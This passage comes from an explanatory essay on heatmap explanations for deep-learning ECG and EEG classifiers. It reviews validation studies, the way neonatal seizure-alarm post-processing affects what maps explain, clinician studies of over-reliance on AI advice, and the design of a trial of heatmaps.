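On real data, the evidence for the filter comes from chosen examples. In one infarction heartbeat, the average map highlighted a steep rise at the start of the ST segment, a decline after a peak, and another peak near the end. The filter left only the steep rise, a known sign of infarction. The second example is from a dataset of 883 patients who had stomach or bowel surgery, 232 of whom developed an infection. The network classified 20-day series of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. In one infected patient, the filter left only a rise around days 12 and 13. This also fits what doctors expect, since the marker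 normally falls after surgery and often rises again with an infection.

Wickstrøm and colleagues don't report deleting the surviving regions to see whether the predictions changed. The ensembles classified ECG200 about as well as the single networks, detecting 75.5% of infarctions compared with 74.1%. A hospital that runs a single network would need that network's map, because the ensemble's average map explains the ensemble's predictions, not the single network's. But its engineers could train ten copies to check whether networks that fit the data equally well produce different maps.

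### Averaging over thousands of heartbeats

Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, averaged maps over many heartbeats instead of many networks. They trained a convolutional network on 8,482 single-channel ECGs, 771 of them with atrial fibrillation. They scaled the CAMs to between 0 and 1, aligned them on the R peaks, and averaged them over 3,839 beats from the fibrillation recordings in the test set. Because the average covers so many beats, a few well-chosen examples can't produce a pattern in it.

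They also trained the network with a penalty for learning features that statistically depended on a set of hand-designed features, which they supplied separately. When the supplied features described the intervals between R peaks, the average heatmap was highest near the expected P wave. When the supplied features described the P wave, it was highest at the start of the R peak. When the penalty covered both sets, the learned features alone gave an accuracy of 52%, compared with 94% without the penalty and 50% for guessing.

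Beer and colleagues conclude that the network mostly rediscovers known signs of atrial fibrillation. The drop in accuracy is better evidence for this than the maps, but the penalty may remove too much. When the penalty covered only the intervals, the learned features reached 57%, although hand-designed P-wave features alone reach 87.3%. They attribute this to the correlation between interval and P-wave features. The penalty could also have removed unknown features that correlate with the known ones, so the 52% doesn't show that there was nothing else to find.

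To check the averages, they shifted the alignment points by random amounts, and the peaks faded. The peaks therefore follow the heartbeat, but this doesn't show which samples the network used. Based on the layer sizes, a single time step in the network's heatmap can depend on at least 45 seconds of ECG, which is longer than the average recording.

Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) controlled this range directly in *xECGArch*. They trained one network with a receptive field of 0.6 seconds, too short to compare several beats, and another with 10 seconds. On 986 test ECGs, the F1 score for atrial fibrillation was 94.2% for the short-range network, 95.1% for the long-range network and 95.4% for the two combined. They then traced each output back to the input samples with deep Taylor decomposition and averaged the results over all beats. In recordings without fibrillation, the short-range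 network's map was highest on the P wave. The long-range network's map was highest on the QRS complexes, which suggests that it used rhythm.

These averages depend on the attribution method. Goettling and colleagues compared 13 methods with deletion tests, scored so that higher is better. When they replaced deleted samples by interpolating between the remaining ones, deep Taylor decomposition scored 0.546 on the short-range network and gradient × input scored 0.270. When they used zeros instead, the scores were 0.209 and 0.529. They sensibly preferred interpolation because deleting random samples that way barely disturbed the network. But the average map from gradient × input, which scored higher of the two with zeros, was highest before the P wave instead of on it.

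Averaging by heartbeat also hides anything without a fixed place in the beat. In atrial fibrillation, small irregular fibrillatory waves replace the P wave and can appear anywhere. *Morphology Features Self-Learned by Explainable Deep Learning for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Hammer, Malberg and Schmidt, 2024) therefore located these waves individually. It found them in 277 of 477 correctly classified ECGs, and relevance inside the waves was 13.5% higher than across the whole recordings.

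This test is partly circular. Hammer and colleagues tried 22 settings for the wave detector, kept the one that gave the highest relevance inside the detected waves, and then used the same recordings to test whether that relevance was high. Some of the 13.5% may come from the choice of setting. They could have avoided this by choosing the setting on half the recordings and measuring relevance on the other half.

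### Changing the heartbeats themselves

The strongest evidence about what a network used comes from an experiment that needs no heatmap. In *A Comprehensive Explanation Framework for Biomedical Time Series Classification*, Ivaturi, Gadaleta and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 8,528 ECGs from the same public dataset that Beer and colleagues used. They then stretched or compressed the intervals between R peaks to make them equal within each recording. Only 34% of the ECGs that the network had correctly classified as atrial fibrillation kept that classification. The network therefore depended on irregular timing, which a per-timestep heatmap cannot show.

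They also divided each interval into eight segments, one of which usually contains the P wave. Flattening that segment in fibrillation recordings made the network classify 4.9% more of them as fibrillation. Replacing it with the same segment from a random other ECG, which usually adds a P wave, reduced the number by 17.6%.

Ivaturi and colleagues used heatmaps only for selected ECGs. In one recording labelled normal, the map highlighted a premature beat, which probably explains why the network classified the recording as another arrhythmia. Their comparison of three architectures, with accuracies between 82% and 85%, shows that networks with similar accuracy can use different evidence. In two of them, the P wave had little influence on the fibrillation score. In the third, its presence raised the score, the opposite of what a cardiologist would expect.

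*Quantified Explainability* (2022) tested maps on real ECGs in which the relevant beat was known. Each input was an image of six heartbeats, labelled normal or abnormal based on only the first beat in one dataset and only the last in the other. The networks were about 92% and 94% accurate. The labelled beat received between 8.8% and 32.4% of the attribution, depending on the conditions. An even spread over the six beats would put about 17% on each, so the lower results do not support the paper's conclusion that the networks focused around the right beat. However, some attribution to the other beats is legitimate, because a beat is premature only in relation to its neighbours.

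### Sorting moments into clusters

In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) replaced the single score with categories. They used the feature maps from the last three blocks of a residual network to group time steps with similar values into 20 clusters. Each cluster has a colour, which fades where a time step doesn't clearly belong to one cluster. This keeps uncertain time steps visible, whereas the filter of Wickstrøm and colleagues sets them to zero.

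The clusters matched the waves of the heartbeat, although nobody had labelled the waves for the network. The start, peak and end of the T wave fell into three different clusters, a difference that one score per moment cannot show. Some clusters were more common in ECGs that the network classified as normal, and others in ECGs with a particular disease.

To check how much information the clusters kept, Boubekki and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the share of each recording that fell into each cluster. It reached an F1 score of 0.66 against the true labels, compared with 0.69 for the network itself and 0.22 for the same kind of classifier on the raw signal. The clusters therefore keep most of the useful information, but because the method ignores the network's final classification layer, a cluster can be typical of a disease without having affected the diagnosis. The clusters' certainty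 also differed strikingly from Grad-CAM, and they say the relationship between the two is still unclear.

The cluster maps did help to find errors in the data. One ECG was labelled normal, but the network predicted changes in the ST segment or T wave. A clinical review found signs of an old infarction and concluded that the label was wrong. The clusters also marked three abnormal beats in a ten-second recording that the network had classified as normal. These are chosen examples too, but an expert can verify each one by looking at the ECG.

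### Familiar signs and new discoveries

*Multi-Level Explainable AI for ECG-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, from December 2025, treats agreement with medical knowledge as validation of its explanations. The beats that its explanation methods ranked highest lacked P waves and had irregular intervals. But almost any beat from a patient in atrial fibrillation lacks a P wave, so randomly chosen beats would probably have shown the same.

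*ECG-XPLAIM*, from October 2025, cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 43% of studies did not assess their explanations, 37% compared them with earlier literature, and only 11% used quantitative measures or statistics.

Comparing heatmaps with known signs can't validate a new sign. The sleep experiment by Beer and colleagues came closest to searching for one. They trained a network to recognise REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, from 30-second stretches of EEG. The heatmap averaged over 5,556 eye movements, which they located with a separate sensor, showed only noise. After they penalised features related to the EEG's frequency content, a clear peak appeared at the eye movements, while accuracy barely changed (90.2% against 90.9%). This suggests that the EEG contains traces of eye movements that a network can use. However, they had chosen eye movements in advance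 to simulate a discovery, and eye movements are part of the definition of REM sleep.

Networks that predict future atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm may offer a better opportunity, because cardiologists have fewer established signs for this task. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a January 2026 review, reports that heatmaps for these networks highlight the last part of the P wave. This region is credible because large population studies in Framingham and Copenhagen have linked longer P waves to later fibrillation. But those studies measured P waves directly and did not follow up on a pattern found by a heatmap.

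Someone has to define what is unusual about a highlighted region before it can count as a discovery. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this step to an expert. For the P wave, the unusual feature might be the slope of its last 30 milliseconds. Researchers could then measure that slope in patients from another hospital and test whether it predicts fibrillation better than P-wave duration alone.

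## Using heatmaps at the bedside

A heatmap explains a network's output for a few seconds of EEG, but a nurse at the cot responds to an alarm, which depends on more than a minute of recording. The map can therefore show high values when there is no alarm, or low values during one. There is little evidence that heatmaps improve clinicians' decisions. Small studies of ECG maps found no clear benefit, and in a large randomised study, explanations that pointed to a model's fault did little to stop clinicians from following the model.

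### From the network's output to the alarm

The 2020 system of O'Shea and colleagues processes the network's output in several steps before it marks a seizure. Daly, Lightbody and Temko (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of deep learning know-how and data*, used the same post-processing for a newer detector and describe it in more detail. The steps are:

1. Average the probabilities from three trained copies of the network. Windows start one second apart, so this gives one value per second.
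2. Replace each value with the average over the 60 seconds centred on it.
3. Compare the result with the average of the previous ten minutes, to allow for the baby's background level.
4. Mark a seizure where the adjusted value is above a threshold, and extend it by 30 seconds at each end. The extension is called a collar.

The averaging in step 1 already means that no single network's map exactly explains the system's decision. Suppose the three networks assign probabilities of 0.97, 0.40 and 0.25 to a window. The system uses the average, 0.54, but each network has its own map, and retrained networks can highlight different parts of the same recording. Averaging the evidence differences would give an exact map only if the system averaged log-odds instead of probabilities. In this example, averaging log-odds would give a probability of 0.66, not 0.54.

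Smoothing has a larger effect. Suppose eight of the 60 values are 0.97 and the other 52 are 0.05. Their average is

(8 × 0.97 + 52 × 0.05) / 60 = 0.17,

so with a threshold of 0.5 there is no alarm. One brief artefact could produce all eight high values, because every moment of EEG lies in eight overlapping windows. At least 30 of the 60 values would have to be 0.97 to reach the threshold.

The same arithmetic can make the alarm miss a real seizure. A ten-second seizure overlaps at most 18 windows, so even if the network gave each of them 0.97, the average would reach only 0.33. The alarm could stay silent even though the heatmap was warm for the whole seizure. A lower threshold would catch the seizure but would also cause more false alarms.

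Because the system adjusts for background, the same EEG with the same heatmap can trigger an alarm for one baby and not for another. Daly and colleagues don't give a formula, but suppose the system simply subtracts the ten-minute average. A smoothed value of 0.60 becomes 0.55 in a quiet recording with an average of 0.05, but 0.20 in a recording where a breathing artefact has kept the average at 0.40. Only the first baby's alarm would sound. The real rule is probably subtler, because simple subtraction would also gradually cancel a long seizure, and some of the Cork seizures lasted over half an hour.

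The collar has the opposite effect, because it adds recording that the network scored low. For example, if a run of 60 values at 0.97 has values of 0.05 on either side, and we ignore the background adjustment, the smoothed curve stays above a threshold of 0.5 for about a minute. The collar then doubles the marked period to two minutes, half of which the network scored 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, the smoothed curve is above the threshold for only about 23 seconds, and the collar extends the marked period to 83 seconds. The extra time makes more sense here, since it restores the part of the seizure that smoothing removed.

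The alarm also comes late. The centred average for each second needs the next 30 seconds of outputs, so the newest EEG on the screen is more recent than the EEG being classified. Daly and colleagues report a 30-second delay, which they attribute to the collar and consider acceptable. A nurse who looks at the latest part of the map when the alarm sounds may therefore be looking in the wrong place.

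Software could show the nurse these steps. Below the EEG, it could plot the probability for each second, the smoothed and adjusted curve, and the threshold, with the collar shaded separately. The nurse could then see whether an alarm came from one strong burst or from a minute of moderately high values, and open the heatmap for the seconds that contributed most.

The detector's published accuracy also depends on post-processing. O'Shea and colleagues calculated the test AUC after these steps and the validation AUC without them, and say this is why the test figures are higher. They suggest that a network that accepts longer inputs could learn the post-processing during training. Its heatmap would then explain an output much closer to the alarm.

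### How doctors judged ECG heatmaps

Doctors have found it hard to connect ECG heatmaps with the features they normally use. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG and drew Grad-CAM maps for its predictions. Two practising physicians, with experience in fields such as general practice and endocrinology, examined maps of normal ECGs without knowing the patients' sex. The sample contained the 15 maps for which the network was most certain, which favoured the method.

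Neither physician found a part of the heartbeat that the maps consistently highlighted. They had expected the highlighting to fall on the same part of every QRS complex, as it would if the network used the shape of the beat, but it usually didn't. They agreed that the maps did not help identify differences between the sexes, and their confidence in the network fell.

Storås and colleagues blame this on the explanation method, not the network. But the network classified only 74% of the test ECGs correctly, so lower confidence may have been an improvement. Predicting sex was also a hard test for any explanation, because doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG and had no established signs to compare with the map.

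Some of the trouble may come from showing evidence for only one class. About 93% of the maps for women were almost entirely dark blue, the colour for low importance, compared with 60% of those for men. The physicians suggested that the network had learned signs of a male ECG and classified the rest as female. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a network that worked this way could easily produce dark blue maps for women. A map of the evidence difference, with separate colours for the two classes, might have been more informative.

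In *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, Neves, Folgado and colleagues measured readers' diagnoses as well as their opinions. Three readers each classified a heartbeat in 20 ECGs, then saw a coloured explanation and could change their answer. Before seeing the explanations, the cardiologist, with over 15 years' experience, was right in 70% of cases, the recent medical graduate in 80% and the resident in geriatrics in 65%.

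The colours changed five of the 60 answers: one from wrong to right, two from right to wrong, and two from one wrong answer to another. That is too few to distinguish a small benefit from a small harm. The results suggest that the colours seldom affected the diagnosis, and all three readers rated their overall usefulness at 2 out of 5. The explanations came from methods that probe a model from the outside, so the results apply only indirectly to CAM.

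The readers' comments help explain the low rating. To recognise a fusion beat, in which a normal and an abnormal impulse merge, doctors compare the lengths of certain intervals with those in an ordinary beat. The colours highlighted other waves and intervals. The graduate said that ECG readers learn to look for "different clues". The cardiologist added that doctors normally read much longer strips and know the patient's history.

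Neves and colleagues distinguish explaining why a diagnosis is true from explaining why the system gave it, and conclude that coloured ECGs mostly do the second. An engineer who wants to know why the network failed needs that kind of explanation, but a doctor with a patient to treat usually needs to know why the diagnosis is true.

Clinicians may still like heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust. But these ratings don't show that the maps improve diagnoses.

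### Accuracy with and without explanations

The most encouraging EEG study used similar recordings instead of heatmaps as explanations. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a network that compares each new EEG with stored examples and calculates its class scores from the similarities. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified 100 recordings from intensive-care patients as seizures, one of four seizure-like patterns, or other. They did this once with the system's help and once without, in random order and two weeks apart.

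Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and every participant improved. The order was random, so practice can't explain the whole gain. However, the screen showed the predicted probability of each class next to the similar example, and no group saw the predictions alone. Non-experts could have improved greatly by copying a good prediction and ignoring the example. The study supports the system as a whole but can't show how much the explanation added.

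The recordings were also easier to classify than those from a ward. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers in each class. In continuous monitoring, seizures are rare and many stretches are ambiguous.

One study of brain scans tested an AI's predictions with and without a heatmap. According to the systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a gradient-based heatmap. The 0.8-point increase after adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it may have come from practice, because the neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

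Other kinds of explanation may be easier to use. In another experiment from the review, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual explanations or one of two highlighting methods. Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, so clinicians might respond differently.

### When the model is wrong

An explanation is most valuable when the model is wrong, because it could stop the clinician from following the wrong prediction. Following a system's wrong output is called over-reliance. Good average accuracy among clinicians can hide over-reliance, because accepting correct predictions raises the average even if they never catch an error.

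In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this directly with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was a cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

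| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model reduced accuracy to about 62%, and adding explanations raised it only to about 64%. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so the explanations might have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they clearly didn't restore the lost accuracy.

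The clinicians missed the model's bias even though the explanations contained evidence of it. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. From this, clinicians could have concluded that the model was using age as a shortcut.

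The parallel with seizure detection is fairly close. When a breathing artefact causes a false alarm and the heatmap correctly highlights it, the map helps only if the nurse recognises the waveform as breathing, which takes much of the expertise that the detector was supposed to replace. Otherwise, the nurse may take warm colours over a rhythmic trace as confirmation of a seizure.

*To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, gives the broader argument against relying on explanations. Clinicians may reasonably care more about whether a system is accurate and well validated than about how it reaches its output. The paper also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Another objection is that clinicians may disagree on the right answer.

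That last objection applies to neonatal EEG. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each of three experts marked a seizure in the Helsinki recordings. All three agreed on only about 53% of the time that at least one of them marked as seizure. If a clinician thinks a highlighted rhythm isn't a seizure, an expert could still agree with the detector.

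There are also good arguments for showing where a model found its evidence. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction if they can't tell whether it relies on the heart's activity or on an artefact. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* argues that every prediction should come with an explanation because the doctor is responsible for the decision. But a wrong map doesn't meet that need. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that explanations can add uncertainty if they are unstable and don't accurately reflect the model.

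I think validation matters more than explanations for an alarm on a ward, because staff have to respond quickly and often can't read the EEG themselves. Explanations are more useful when an expert has time to check them.

### Neonatal detectors since 2020

Detectors have improved considerably since the Cork heatmap. Hogan and colleagues developed their networks on recordings from 202 newborns and validated them on recordings from another 130. Their largest network has 21 million parameters and classifies 16 seconds of one channel at a time. On the Helsinki recordings it reached an AUC of 98.2%, compared with 95.6% for the 2020 detector.

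AUC is a poor guide to how many false alarms a ward would get. The smallest network that Hogan and colleagues trained had an AUC of 98.0% on the same recordings, close to the largest network's, but made about ten times as many false detections. On 51 newborns from Cork, the largest network averaged 0.36 false detections an hour, or nearly nine a day for each baby.

Kljajic and colleagues show why a detector can have a high AUC and still give mostly false alarms when seizures are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of seizure time and 90% of background time, and there are 50 hours of background for every hour of seizure. In those 51 hours, it correctly marks 0.9 hours as seizure and wrongly marks five, so only about 15% of the marked time is seizure. The AUC would be the same if there were equal amounts of seizure and background. To be useful with such a detector, a heatmap has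 to help staff dismiss false alarms.

Hogan and colleagues also compared their network with human experts by replacing one expert at a time with the network and measuring the change in Fleiss' kappa, a score of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa fell by 0.094 on the Cork recordings and 0.082 on the Helsinki ones. Neither fall was statistically significant, and they concluded that the network performed at expert level.

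A non-significant difference is weak evidence of equivalence, because small or noisy studies are more likely to produce that result. Kljajic and colleagues, who include two members of Hogan's team, therefore propose a stricter test. They measure how much agreement among the human experts varies, use this to set a margin, and require the 5th percentile of the change in kappa to lie above it. In simulations with known experts and non-experts, this test separated the two groups very well. Tests that only required a model to match any one expert, or that compared AUC between pairs of raters, barely separated them.

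An older, publicly available detector failed the stricter test on the Helsinki data, although an earlier study had reported that it was not inferior to experts. The margin in the stricter test was a fall of 0.077. The network of Hogan and colleagues had an average fall of 0.082 on the same recordings, so it would apparently fail too, unless differences in the calculation explain the gap. Kljajic and colleagues don't report testing that network. The claim that it performs at expert level therefore depends on which test one accepts, though failing the stricter one wouldn't make it a poor detector.

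Both papers treat these results as preparation for clinical studies. Kljajic and colleagues leave clinical decisions, workflow and acceptable false-alarm rates for later work. Hogan and colleagues suggest that staff could read the network's output over time directly. The output of their larger networks stayed closer to zero between seizures, which makes the curve easier to interpret.

*A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* describes a randomised trial of such a curve, produced by ANSeR, an older detector that uses hand-designed features. Eight centres in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK took part between 2015 and 2017. The researchers randomly assigned 132 newborns to EEG with a live display of seizure probability and 132 to EEG alone, then measured how accurately staff identified babies with seizures and the hours in which seizures occurred. Hogan and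 colleagues cite the trial as evidence that automated detection can be useful in the clinic. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a review, describes it as the only published randomised trial of automated detection in newborns at the time. The display showed a probability but no heatmap, so the trial did not test what a heatmap would add.

### What regulators ask for

Barnett and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Union, through its data protection regulation, have called for medical AI to be interpretable and explainable. Jabbour and colleagues write that recent guidance is partly meant to reduce the harm from models' errors, but the explanations in their study did not reduce that harm. Neither paper describes a rule that specifically requires heatmaps.

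A manufacturer could add a heatmap without making its alarm much easier to understand. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* distinguishes between explanations that physicians can understand, clarity about a model's inner workings, and transparency, which means a clear, reproducible and justified process. A heatmap of the final layer offers some clarity about the network's inner workings. Transparency would also require the manufacturer to publish the smoothing, background adjustment, threshold and collar it uses. For an alarm, these details are probably more useful than a heatmap alone.

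### Finding errors and speeding up review

Engineers can already use heatmaps to look for faults in a detector. They could collect a few hundred false alarms, sort them by the waveform under the warmest cells, and might find that many involve a pulse or a loose electrode. They would then check each suspicion with a deletion test that includes the post-processing before changing the detector, so an imperfect map does little harm here.

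Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues (2016) did this kind of analysis without heatmaps in *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*. They estimated how automated detectors use different features of seizures, and report that the method led to a significant improvement in ANSeR.

An expert reviewing a long recording might also use heatmaps to decide where to look first. The expert would still have to read the EEG around each highlight and check some unhighlighted stretches, because the detector may have missed a seizure there. The probability curve may work just as well, so the heatmap would be useful here only if it saved more time than the curve does.

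The evidence doesn't support using a heatmap to decide whether an alarm is genuine, so a nurse shouldn't treat a baby because the map looks convincing, or ignore an alarm because the map looks odd.

### A trial of heatmaps

A useful trial would compare at least three displays: EEG alone, EEG with the probability curve, and EEG with both the curve and a heatmap. The difference between the last two would show the heatmap's contribution, which Barnett and colleagues' design couldn't isolate. A fourth display could colour the highest-voltage stretches, the same control as in the deletion test.

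The trial would have to include the detector's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a pilot study, tested only correct advice, so the improvement it found doesn't show how explanations affect people who receive bad advice. A seizure study could use equal numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed seizures and correctly silent stretches, and report accuracy separately for each. Otherwise, a gain on correct alarms could hide a loss on false ones. Readers should also see a final set of recordings in realistic proportions, because people may become less careful when seizures are rare.

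A trial comparing the heatmap with the curve would need far more readings than the ECG studies had; Neves and colleagues had 60. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time with the curve and 75% with the heatmap. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,250 independent readings for each display. Readings by the same person or of the same baby are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

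If the heatmap passed such a test, the next trial could take place on wards. Hogan and colleagues cite a study in which staff treated only 11% of seizures within an hour of onset, even though EEG monitoring was readily available. Time to treatment would therefore be a sensible main outcome, along with the number of babies treated for seizures they didn't have. The trial should also record how long staff spend on each alarm, because a map that takes a minute to interpret could delay treatment even if it slightly improves accuracy.
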